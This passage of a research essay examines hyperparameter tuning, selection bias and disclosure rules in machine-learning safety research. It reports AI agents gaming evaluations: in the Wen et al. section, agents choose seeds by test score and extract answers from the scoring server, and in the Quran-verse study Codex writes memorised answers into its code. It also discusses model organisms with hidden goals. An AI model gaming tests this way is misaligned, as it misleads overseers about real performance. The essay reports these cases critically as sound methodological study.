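| Leaving out one training domain at a time | 36.3 | 34.2 |
| Oracle selection | 70.2 | 58.5 |

IRM leads by 11.7 points with oracle selection but has no lead with ordinary validation. Both rules selected from the same 20 trained models, so good IRM models existed, but ordinary validation did not select them. This is expected when colour is a reliable clue in all the training domains, because a model that ignores colour does worse there than one that relies on it.

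The loss was usually much smaller. Averaged over all seven datasets, oracle selection raised plain training's score by 1.9 points and IRM's by 3.2. The pair also allowed only 20 checks against the test domain per algorithm and did not use those checks to choose when to stop training, so freer access could have produced larger gains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm is incomplete without a way to choose its hyperparameters, and that researchers should label oracle results as such. By that standard, a method for reducing concealed deception should come with a way to choose settings that doesn't require knowing which answers were deceptive. Dorna and colleagues did something similar for unlearning by leaving privacy out of their tuning score.

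### How well settings carry over

The loss is small if the configurations that do well where labels exist also do well where they don't. Two studies from 2026 measured this outside safety research and got very different results.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image classifiers with 64 configurations on each of eight tasks and measured them all on the unseen domain. Ordinary validation worked well. Its ranking of the configurations had an average correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on the unseen domain, and the configuration it selected was on average 0.9 points below the best of the 64. The median configuration was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best, depending on the task.

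Zaveri then used these results to try to design a better selection rule. The rule kept the 16 configurations with the best ordinary validation scores, then chose the one that did best, and most consistently, on training domains held out one at a time. Zaveri fixed the rule before testing it on 14 domains from two new datasets. Its average gain over ordinary validation was 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960, and it did better on five domains and worse on nine. On all 14, its chosen configuration had a better consistency score than the one chosen by ordinary validation. The rule therefore improved the score it was built to maximise, but with no detectable benefit on the new data.

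In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), validation rankings sometimes failed to predict rankings on new data. The team trained 48 configurations on each of several biological prediction tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks about the properties of small molecules, but 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks.

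In the task with the negative correlation, the models learned from protein variants with low fitness, a measure of how well the protein performs, and then had to rank new variants that were all fitter than the best one in training. The configurations that did best on the new variants had about twice the learning rate and four times the network width of those selected by validation score. The parallel with safety is loose, but people who supervise a system more capable than themselves would also have labels only for the easier part of its work.

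Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried to choose models without any labels from the new data, using measurements of the trained network. One measurement was based on the size of the network's internal signals. In all 20 repetitions of a protein task, choosing models with it gave lower average error than choosing them by validation. But the networks chosen this way had typically collapsed and gave almost the same prediction for every protein, which made them useless for ranking variants. A safety team that selects for the absence of suspicious behaviour could similarly choose a model that refuses nearly everything.

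### Weak-to-strong supervision

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a safety experiment built around missing labels. The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model stood in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. The team trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They hoped the student would use what it already knew to do better than the small model.

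For comparison, the team also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 85%, the PGR is 0.75. The PGR magnifies small differences in the student's accuracy when the supervisor and ceiling are close. One extra point of accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR when the gap is 20 points, but 0.2 when it is five.

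The team tested GPT-4 and smaller models from the same family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Its best method for the language tasks added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the added term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

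The student never trained on correct labels, but Burns and colleagues disclose that they used those labels to check methods many times during development, so the labels still influenced the results. To limit this effect, they tuned hyperparameters only on smaller models and on eight of the 22 datasets, and kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of development. The GPT-4 results therefore test whether choices made using correct labels on smaller models carry over to a larger one, and they seem to. The reported median still includes the datasets used for tuning.

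The confidence term also relied on knowing how common each label was. It assumed an even split between positive and negative examples, which was roughly true because the team had used the true labels to balance each dataset. This assumption usually made little difference but improved results significantly in a few settings. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues suggest estimating the split from the weak supervisor's labels.

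They also measured how much results improved when they used the correct answers to decide when to stop training. Students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best true accuracy gave a PGR 10 percentage points higher than stopping when the student agreed best with the weak labels. The team calls using the correct answers this way "cheating" and does not count it as a valid method. For the chatbot preferences, it added about 5 points compared with training to the end.

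The advantage was smaller for a method that depended less on stopping at the right time. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, using the true labels to choose when to stop raised PGR by about 15 points with ordinary training and about 5 with the confidence term. These figures are slightly too high because the best of many noisy test scores is partly luck. They still directly measure the loss that the missing-answers argument predicts, but only for one training setting, the stopping time.

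### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, an experiment in which AI agents searched for better weak-to-strong methods. The weak teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000.

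Each agent began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data, and could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings. The team removed all labels from the agents' workspaces. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which compared them with the correct answers and returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked, so the team wrote that "essentially our test set is a validation set".

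The agents used this access in ways the team had not foreseen. In an extreme case, one agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. A lucky seed then influenced both the reported score and the training of later models. Agents also extracted answers from the server for the five test examples they were least sure about, by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

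Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed these tricks only when the cap was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours of work. At higher limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task. Neither account estimates how much choosing seeds added to the 0.97.

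The 0.23 score also came from much less effort. Two people spent seven days tuning existing methods, about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day, while the agents were free to invent new methods. The difference between the scores therefore reflects better ideas, a larger search and repeated selection on the test set. It is good evidence that the agents made progress on this task, but it doesn't show how the older methods would have done with 800 hours of tuning.

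### Transfer to mathematics, code and production

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on the new tasks of judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human-tuned result for code. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the judgements the student made before training, which were much less accurate for code.

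The 0.97 probably did not come mainly from lucky seeds on one test set, because the method also reached 0.94 on a different task. But the team allowed fresh hyperparameter tuning on the new tasks, while keeping the methods otherwise unchanged. The result therefore supports the claim that the idea transfers, but it is weaker evidence that the same settings would have worked, as a developer without labels would need them to.

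The team also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful answers. The method compares the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's preferences to estimate where the teacher is likely to be wrong. It then corrects the labels, trains the student on them, and repeats the process with the student's predictions. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the small-model experiment, but in production its best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

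Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's initial preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. They measured these preferences by having the model choose "A" or "B" in a single token. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, and suggest letting it reason before choosing. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets, which may be absent elsewhere.

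Anthropic describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical account lists a different one, with a PGR of 0.93, and the best score was 0.97. It is therefore unclear how the top method would have done in production. The team could compare configurations on a held-out evaluation and report the best, so a lack of labels does not explain the trial's failure. A method can lose its advantage in a new setting even when the developer can measure the result.

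Anthropic found more encouraging evidence of transfer in a later study of automated safety research, where the best methods still worked on benchmarks withheld from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

### Whether the answers will be missing

For many safety properties, developers have labels. Anyone can check whether a model refused to explain how to build a bomb. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, point out that public benchmarks already measure many failures, including deception. A deception benchmark usually works because its makers know the truth and can compare it with the model's answer. The argument that answers will be missing in deployment applies to cases where nobody knows the truth, or where the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test.

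Researchers can create labels for hidden failures by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a flaw, such as pursuing a secret goal. They know which answers the flaw affects, so they can tune a safety method until it removes the flaw and then apply the same configuration to an ordinary model. This works if the configurations that remove a planted flaw also remove one that arose naturally. In the earlier notation, it requires a high $r$, which nobody can measure without examples of the natural flaw.

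Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute discuss this difficulty in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do safety research. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically wrong. Deciding how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about a real model may be both. They argue that such tasks are common in safety research because researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to use substitutes and then judge how relevant the results are.

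They next argue that training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are harder to find. In most sciences, later experiments or practical failures would eventually expose such errors, but with a sufficiently dangerous model, the first practical failure could be a catastrophe. This could happen even if the agents aren't sabotaging the research.

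Bowkis and colleagues also warn against treating related results as independent. Suppose a developer runs ten tests, each with a 10% chance of missing a deceptive model. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten use the same kind of model organism, and there is a 5% chance that its deception is so unlike real deception that every test fails, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Tuning a method on all ten would not help, because the same mistaken assumption would affect every score.

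This argument concerns future systems, and the paper does not measure how often reviewers miss errors in safety research. It also concedes that many errors in current AI research are fairly easy to catch, and that misaligned models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or act in obviously deceptive ways. Developers therefore often have usable labels for current models. The missing-answers argument becomes stronger if models get better at concealment or take on work that people can't check.

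Researchers can estimate in advance how much they lose by tuning without the correct answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. A team could choose configurations using the non-experts' verdicts, then use the experts' labels to see how much better the choice could have been. Burns and colleagues made a similar comparison, using weak labels and then true ones to decide when to stop training.

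### Developers with larger tuning budgets

A developer may also tune a method much more than the academics who proposed it did, in which case the published score might understate the developer's results. Lambert's estimate of the compute used to develop a recipe suggests how large the difference in tuning could be.

More tuning can compensate for a moderately good substitute score but not for a poor one. The best-of-$n$ constant for 500 tries is 3.04, so under the earlier assumptions, a developer who tries 500 configurations with a substitute that has a correlation of 0.62 does as well as an academic who tries 20 with the true labels. With a correlation of 0.3, the developer would need more than a billion tries. If the correlation is negative, as on the protein task where validation failed, further tuning makes the chosen model worse.

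The half-point gain in the production trial gives a little evidence about what developers achieve in practice. Anthropic's researchers tried only one idea and one way of reading the model's preferences, so a longer effort might have produced a larger gain.

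## Reporting rules and preregistration

Readers can take into account a search of 500 configurations, or tuning with labels that a developer would lack, only if the paper discloses it. Machine-learning conferences have required some disclosure since 2019, but their rules cover an experiment's final settings much better than the search that led to them.

### What conferences ask authors to disclose

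NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to complete a reproducibility checklist for every paper submitted in 2019, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reprints the list. One item covered "the range of hyper-parameters considered", the "method to select the best hyper-parameter configuration" and the settings used. Others covered "the exact number of evaluation runs", "clearly defined error bars" and a description of the computing infrastructure.

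Language-processing conferences adopted a more demanding checklist in 2020, based on the one Dodge and colleagues proposed in *Show Your Work*. Authors had to say whether their paper reported the bounds for each hyperparameter, the number of search trials, and the exact number of training and evaluation runs (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023, *Reproducibility in NLP*). A reader who knows the number of trials and the spread of the scores can roughly estimate the selection bias in a best result.

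The NeurIPS guidelines for 2026 are longer than the 2019 list but less specific about hyperparameter search. They ask whether authors specified their hyperparameters and "how they were chosen", but don't mention ranges or the number of trials. The guidance on error bars has improved, since authors should now state which source of variation the bars capture, so readers can tell whether the team retrained its models or only retested them. Authors should also estimate their total compute and "disclose whether the full research project required more compute than the experiments reported", for example because of "preliminary or failed experiments".

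The hypothetical team that tried 50 configurations of its own method and one of the baseline could satisfy all of these items. It would list its final settings, explain that it chose them on validation data, add error bars from repeated tests, and note that the project used more compute than the paper reports. Readers would still not know how unequal the tuning was. The NeurIPS checklist mentions baselines only in the item on code, which counts them among the main results that others should be able to reproduce. No item covers the researchers' time, the versions of the method they abandoned, or the benchmarks and judges they tried and dropped.

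Two other large conferences ask for less. ICML encourages authors to submit code and considers its availability when choosing papers, but its 2026 author instructions do not mention a checklist. It also publishes the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, so readers can see which experiments the authors added or removed after review. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR has invited authors to include a reproducibility statement since 2022.

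### Compliance and changes in practice

Much of the evidence on compliance comes from authors' own answers. At NeurIPS in 2019, 36% of submissions marked error bars as not applicable. Since 89% said they described how they ran their experiments, at least a quarter of all submissions contained experiments but marked error bars as not applicable. Some answers also seem to have been wrong. About 40% of authors said they had supplied code, but reviewers confirmed this for only 71.5% of those submissions.

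Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. The team suspects that some of these authors ticked every box without checking. More papers seemed to report hyperparameters, validation scores and summary statistics than in manual counts from before the checklist, though the improvement may then have stalled. The earlier counts were made by other people, while the checklist answers came from the papers' own authors, so the comparison will exaggerate the improvement if authors overstate what they reported.

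Coakley and colleagues used language models instead of self-reports to check 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven kinds of documentation, including code, data and hardware. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, but much of the improvement in documentation began before the conferences introduced checklists. At NeurIPS, code sharing grew by about 5 percentage points a year both before and after the 2019 checklist. The clearest sign of an effect is that growth in hardware reporting increased from 0.8 to 11.7 points a year. Descriptions of the experimental setup became more common at NeurIPS after its checklist but less common at AAAI, another AI conference, after its 2021 checklist.

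These comparisons can't separate the effect of the checklists from that of other changes in the field, and the ICML comparison covers only two years after the checklist. None of the seven categories specifically measures the number of tuning trials or the treatment of baselines. The LoRA review by Lee and colleagues, which found that most papers kept to a fixed learning rate, is more informative on those points.

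Papers can keep omitting the same details for years. *Measuring the Re-executability of Published Molecular Docking Claims* (2026) examined 236 papers from 2021 to 2026 that used software to predict how molecules bind to proteins. Overall reporting did not improve over that period, and almost no paper gave its random seed. The study notes that reporting guidelines came out during these years, but the ones it cites date from 2025 and 2026, so they had little time to affect reporting.

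More complete reporting is also only an indirect sign of more reliable results. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026) points out that most research on checklists measures the quality of reporting rather than whether others can reproduce the findings. Coakley and colleagues estimate that the reproducible share of AI papers rose from 28% to 64% in a decade, but they inferred this from documentation. The success rates behind the estimate come from an earlier study of 22 papers, in which researchers reproduced six of the seven papers that shared both code and data, and five of the 15 that shared only data.

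Pineau and colleagues concluded that they had no firm evidence that the NeurIPS programme improved the quality of papers. A randomised experiment could provide such evidence. NeurIPS (2026) already runs randomised experiments on its review process, so it could ask a random half of authors how many tuning trials they ran for each method, then compare how the two groups treat their baselines in the final papers.

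### Preregistering a training experiment

Authors fill in a checklist after they know their results. With preregistration, they publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis beforehand. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials this way, and psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate.

In 2026, Vaccaro proposed extending preregistration to behavioural experiments with AI agents. The proposal includes a table of 31 choices, in seven groups, that researchers could adjust after seeing results. The choices include the model version, the prompt wording, the number of answers sampled, and whether to retry, exclude or count a refusal. The table also lists reporting practices, such as leaving out pilot studies. These experiments use already trained models, so the table doesn't cover learning rates or the tuning of baselines. A team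 comparing training methods would have to add them.

Suppose a team wants to test whether its new refusal training beats DPO. It first develops the method in pilot runs, which it can change freely, and keeps a record of them. It then writes a plan for the comparison that will support its main claim. The plan might fix the following choices.

| Choice | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new method makes the model fulfil fewer harmful requests than DPO does. |
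| Search | Each method gets 20 trials, with listed ranges for its settings. |
| Selection | The team picks the configuration that fulfils the fewest harmful validation requests, among those that stay above a stated level of usefulness. |
| Seeds | The team retrains each chosen configuration with seven new seeds. |
| Checkpoint | The team tests the model saved at the end of training. |
| Evaluation | The plan names the test set, judge version, prompts and temperature. |
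| Failed runs | A run that becomes unstable counts. The team repeats a run only after a hardware fault. |
| Analysis | The team tests one difference at the 5% level and reports its confidence interval. |

The preregistered plan fixes how the team will search for settings, so they don't need to know in advance which settings will work best. It can also include rules for changing the plan. Vaccaro gives the example of adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. A training team could commit to adding two learning rates whenever the best one is at the edge of a method's range, which would have helped in several of the comparisons of unlearning methods.

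Next, the team deposits the plan in a public registry, such as OSF Registries, which records the date. Using Vaccaro's template, the team also confirms that the main experiment has not begun and describes its pilot work, including how many versions it tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. The team then carries out the plan and reports every planned result, including unfavourable ones.

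The team can still explore the results afterwards. For instance, if the new method unexpectedly reduces flattery, the team can report this as exploratory and test it in a second preregistered experiment with new seeds and questions. The team can also depart from the plan if it says so and explains why. If a company withdraws the AI judge halfway through, the paper should name the planned judge and its replacement, and state whether the team had seen any results before it switched. If the team still has scores from the first judge, it can score a sample of the same replies with the new one to show how much the change matters.

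In a registered report, peer reviewers assess the plan before the main experiment, and the journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers can therefore ask for a wider tuning search for the baseline before the researchers use their compute.

Registered reports also give negative results a route to publication. NeurIPS asks reviewers for its main track to accept a negative result only if it is surprising, important and explained by deeper analysis. A sound experiment in which a new safety method fails to beat DPO would probably not qualify, so a team has reason to keep adjusting the method or abandon it without telling anyone. The conference added an official track for reproducibility studies in 2026. The organisers welcome careful failures to reproduce published work (NeurIPS, *MLRC 2026*, 2026), but this does not help teams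 whose methods were never published.

The evidence that preregistration changes results comes mainly from psychology. According to studies cited by Vaccaro, preregistered work tends to report smaller effects and more null results than other work. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have been testing less likely hypotheses. The difference therefore doesn't measure the effect of preregistration alone.

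### Objections to preregistration and disclosure

Critics worry that mandatory preregistration would discourage the unplanned exploration that leads to many discoveries. Developing a training method consists largely of such exploration. Vaccaro replies that researchers remain free to explore as long as they label exploratory results as such. A team developing a training method would then register only the final comparison. That comparison can still be unequal, because the pilot work may have narrowed the search range for the team's own method but not for the baseline. Disclosing the pilot work lets readers see this imbalance, but to remove it, the team would have to do similar pilot work on the baseline.

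Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment with an AI model costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that fast, inexpensive experiments make it easier to keep trying until something works, so committing to a plan in advance is more useful. A team that can't plan its whole training process could still preregister its evaluation, where repeated attempts take the least time and money.

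Researchers can also treat the rules as a formality, or run the experiment first and register it afterwards. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a dated plan, a history of pilot work and shared raw outputs make lying riskier. Publishing checklist answers also helps, because readers can compare them with the paper. NeurIPS now publishes the answers and asks authors to point to the relevant section for each "yes", whereas the language-processing conferences did not show readers the completed checklists.

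Software can check some checklist answers before submission. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports a trial at NeurIPS in which a language model reviewed authors' checklists. Over 70% of surveyed authors said they would change their paper or answers in response, although 20 of 52 respondents complained of inaccurate feedback. Such an assistant can detect that a paper omits the number of trials, but it can't verify a reported number without records of the runs.

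Some machine-learning researchers would rather rely on open code, since anyone can rerun a computer experiment. Reruns do find errors. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted for ICML 2026. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266. In 23%, they falsified or contested at least one claim, though later review overturned some of these verdicts. Many other tests were inconclusive because materials were missing or the tests were too small. But a successful rerun shows only that the published configuration gives the published result. As Vaccaro points out, it doesn't show which other configurations the researchers tried first.

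Small research groups may find these rules hard to afford. The plan above takes 54 training runs (40 for the searches and 14 for the new seeds), compared with 51 in the original invented study. The added cost is therefore small if there is little pilot work, and the plan differs mainly in how it divides the runs between the methods. At the prices that Fraser and colleagues paid to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini, 54 runs would cost about $900 to $2,100. Reinforcement learning on a large model could cost far more, and some groups may be unable to afford enough runs even with a checklist and a plan.

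NeurIPS accepts high computing cost as a reason to omit error bars. Reporting the number of trials, by contrast, takes almost no effort if the team kept count. A small group may still fear that reviewers will penalise it for a modest search. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, but authors cannot be sure that every reviewer will comply.

Companies have other reasons to withhold details, such as protecting private data and commercially valuable code. NeurIPS accepts "no because the code is proprietary" as an answer. In 2019, Pineau and colleagues found that authors from industry often supplied no code at first, but most reported supplying it by the final version. Industry papers were also accepted more often than academics' papers, so the policy did not seem to disadvantage industry authors. A company can usually report how many trials each method got without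 releasing its code, though it may consider the search ranges or total compute valuable to competitors.

Conference rules also don't apply to results that a company publishes on its own website. Readers of those results depend on what the researchers choose to disclose. Wen and colleagues, for example, disclosed that their agents had unlimited access to the test score.

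## Measuring the effort behind a method

If a team ran 200 trials of its own method and ten of the baseline, the comparison was unequal, but a reader can't tell from those counts how much of the gain to discount. One response is to report the gain together with the effort spent on tuning. How much that effort should count against the method depends on who has to repeat it. After a team spends six weeks on a one-time search for a good configuration, a developer who can copy the configuration has almost no tuning to do, while one whose model needs different settings may have to repeat most of the search.

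### Four ways to count effort

The number of configurations tried is the easiest figure to record, and readers need it to estimate selection bias. But configurations can differ greatly in the computing time they take. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared two rules for updating a model's weights, AdamW and the newer Muon, which updates whole matrices of weights at once. They tried 23 configurations of each rule per task. Muon processed training data at 34% to 47% of AdamW's speed, so its 23 configurations take two to three times as much computing time. The count also leaves out any earlier experience that helped a team choose its configurations.

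Compute, usually reported in GPU-hours, accounts for trials of different lengths, but it also rises when a method's code is slow. In a comparison of two optimizers on four tasks, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW on every task when both had processed the same amount of data. When both had trained for the same amount of time, Muon still led on the two image tasks, but AdamW led on the two language tasks. Faster code for Muon could reverse the language result without any change to the method. Published compute can also exceed what a method needs, because researchers who want the best score have little reason to use less. In one experiment in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, cutting the length of training by a fifth raised the median error only from 22.6% to 22.7%.

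Researcher hours cover the reading, debugging and thinking that no training log records. Few teams track them, and an expert may achieve more in an hour than a beginner does in a week. AI agents make the figure even harder to interpret. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents eight H200 processors for 12 hours to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks. People only started the runs, stopped them and collected the files. Once the team had prepared the benchmarks, the improvements took almost no researcher time, but each run could use up to 96 GPU-hours.

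The last unit of effort is a look at the test set, which is any occasion when a test result could have influenced a choice. Some looks reveal much more than others. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write a program that finds Quran verses in speech transcripts, with feedback from a visible evaluation set. In one run, OpenAI's Codex ran 16 experiments and wrote 19 verse numbers directly into its program. Anthropic's Claude Code ran 12 or 13 experiments per run and didn't write in any verse numbers. Over three runs each, Codex's average error was about a tenth of Claude Code's, largely because it had memorised answers. The team then added a hidden test set, removed the expected answers from the feedback, told the agents about the split and isolated the runs from one another. The memorisation stopped and Codex's large lead disappeared,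 but the team made all four changes at once, so we can't tell which one was responsible.

These units cannot be converted into one another, and *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* calls it "nearly impossible" to quantify the tuning effort behind a new algorithm. A paper can still report all four figures for each method, including the baseline, and note any the team did not record.

### Two methods and three budgets

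Suppose the safety gap is the distance between a model's current score and a perfect one. Method A closes 30% of the gap after 200 runs and six researcher-weeks. Method B closes 25% after 10 runs and two days. The gain per run is 0.15 percentage points for A and 2.5 for B, but this ratio is useless for planning because it implies that B would close 500% of the gap in 200 runs.

A developer needs to know what each method achieves with the budget available. Two of the six cells below contain the published results. The other four contain invented numbers to show what further experiments might find.

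| Developer's budget | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| One run on a new model, with the published settings | 21% | 23% |
| 10 runs and two days | 16% | 25% (published) |
| 200 runs and six weeks | 30% (published) | 28% |

With these numbers, a developer with two days should use B, which leads by nine points. A developer with six weeks would gain two points by using A, but might reasonably choose B anyway and spend the remaining weeks on another problem. For a single run, the methods perform almost equally. If B had reached 33% after 200 runs, it would be better at every budget, and the published results do not rule that out.

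Team A could estimate its 10-run figure from its log, without any more training. The formula by Dodge and colleagues simulates a small search by drawing runs at random from the whole log. But over six weeks, the team used what it learned from earlier runs to improve later ones, so the formula's estimate reflects some knowledge that a newcomer would lack. Using the best of the first ten runs in time order avoids this problem. A developer who has read the paper would probably get a result between the two estimates.

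Selection bias also inflates the published figures. If each method's runs differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 200 runs would overstate A by about 5.5 points and the best of 10 would overstate B by about 3.1. Nearly half of A's five-point lead would then come from its extra runs. Fresh runs of both winning configurations would remove this part of the lead and add little to a budget of 200 runs.

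### Curves and fixed allowances

Developers can compare methods at their own tuning budget by plotting the expected best score against the number of trials. The curves often cross, so the best method can depend on the budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) presents such curves for four training algorithms, based on 100 configurations of each. The tests used AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how long an algorithm takes to train various networks to a target accuracy. DiLoCo, which periodically combines many ordinary updates into one larger step, was the best choice with five trials or fewer. Only 1% of its configurations failed badly, compared with about 70% for Muon and for NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. Muon and NAdamW overtook DiLoCo as the number of trials grew.

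An equal-budget comparison uses a single point from these curves, so its result can depend on the budget chosen. Akhtar and colleagues calculated how far a smaller search would fall short of the best of the 23 candidates. With one candidate, the average shortfall was 13.7% for Muon and 7.5% for AdamW. With five it was 1.7% and 0.4%, and with ten it was 0.7% and 0.1%. Comparing the rules only after 23 candidates each hides Muon's disadvantage in very small searches. These figures apply only to these pools of candidates.

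AlgoPerf goes further by including the tuning allowance in its rules. As first proposed, the rules set up two contests. Under external tuning, each entrant submits one range of settings for all tasks. For each task, the organisers draw 20 configurations from that range and score only the fastest. They repeat this five times and take the median, which shows what a typical user of that range could expect. Under self-tuning, the algorithm gets no outside trials, and any time it spends adjusting itself counts towards its score. A researcher who knows that a method needs careful adjustment therefore has to supply a good search range or a program that does the adjusting.

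The first competition cut the number of external tuning trials from 20 to five. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), five entries beat the baseline under external tuning. Under self-tuning, only the winner was competitive, and the others scored significantly below the baseline. The two contests used different baselines, each tuned for its own rules, so their scores cannot be compared directly. Still, the results suggest that speeding up training is easier with even a few external trials per task than with none.

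Entrants can tune as much as they like before they submit. The original rules make this less useful by adding held-out tasks. Once the entries are final, the organisers randomly choose a variant of each known task, for example one with a different activation function. An algorithm that fails on the variant loses its credit for the known task. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* argues that tuning "off the books" should not be a concern if the resulting algorithm works on new tasks.

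A safety contest could borrow much of this design. Entrants would submit a training program and a search range, and the organisers would run 20 trials of every entry and baseline on several safety failures. Inventors would no longer control the baselines their methods are compared with, an arrangement the AlgoPerf founders describe as a conflict of interest. Scoring would be harder, because a safety method has to reduce harm while preserving usefulness, and the organisers would have to decide in advance how much loss of one to accept for a gain in the other.

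### How much a method depends on tuning

Two methods can reach the same score with the same number of trials, yet one may work with a single setting everywhere while the other needs new settings for each task. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure of this difference. Let $g(e,h)$ be the average score on task $e$ with settings $h$, rescaled so that tasks are comparable, and let there be $E$ tasks. The sensitivity of a method is

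$$\Phi = \underbrace{\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \max_h g(e,h)}_{\text{tuned for each task}} \;-\; \underbrace{\max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_e g(e,h)}_{\text{one setting for all}}.$$

Suppose one setting closes 40% of the gap on deception and 10% on flattery, and another closes 10% on deception and 40% on flattery. Using the better setting for each failure closes 40% on average, while using either setting for both closes 25%. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 15 points.

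Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to PPO and several ways of rescaling its inputs and training signals, some of which their inventors had recommended for making tuning easier. They tried 625 settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs each. Every way of rescaling the advantage raised both the tuned score and sensitivity, and two of them raised sensitivity more than the score. A conventional table of tuned scores would show these two as improvements, but they made PPO worse for anyone who wanted a single setting for all five robots, because the score with one fixed setting equals the tuned score minus sensitivity.

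A second measure by Adkins and colleagues is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user has to adjust for each task to get 95% of the fully tuned score. A method that needs one hyperparameter adjusted is much easier to tune than one that needs four, even if their sensitivities are equal.

Kasimbeg and colleagues used a ratio instead of a difference. Their score is the time allowed for a task divided by the time the algorithm needed, or zero if the algorithm would have taken more than twice the allowed time.

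| Algorithm | One setting for all nine tasks | Best setting for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Muon is fastest for a user who tunes for every task, and NAdamW is slightly ahead for a user who does not. Luck probably makes all four algorithms look more sensitive than they are. Picking the best of 100 settings separately for each of the nine tasks favors lucky scores every time, whereas averaging over the tasks cancels out much of the luck.

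Both measures depend on the tasks chosen and the settings tried. A researcher could make a method look less sensitive by adding easy tasks on which every setting works, though rescaling the scores limits this. The measures also need a lot of data. The PPO study took 4.3 million runs, which was feasible only because the simulated robots are small. A safety team could calculate rough versions of both measures from a tuning search it has already done on several failures, if it tried the same settings on each.

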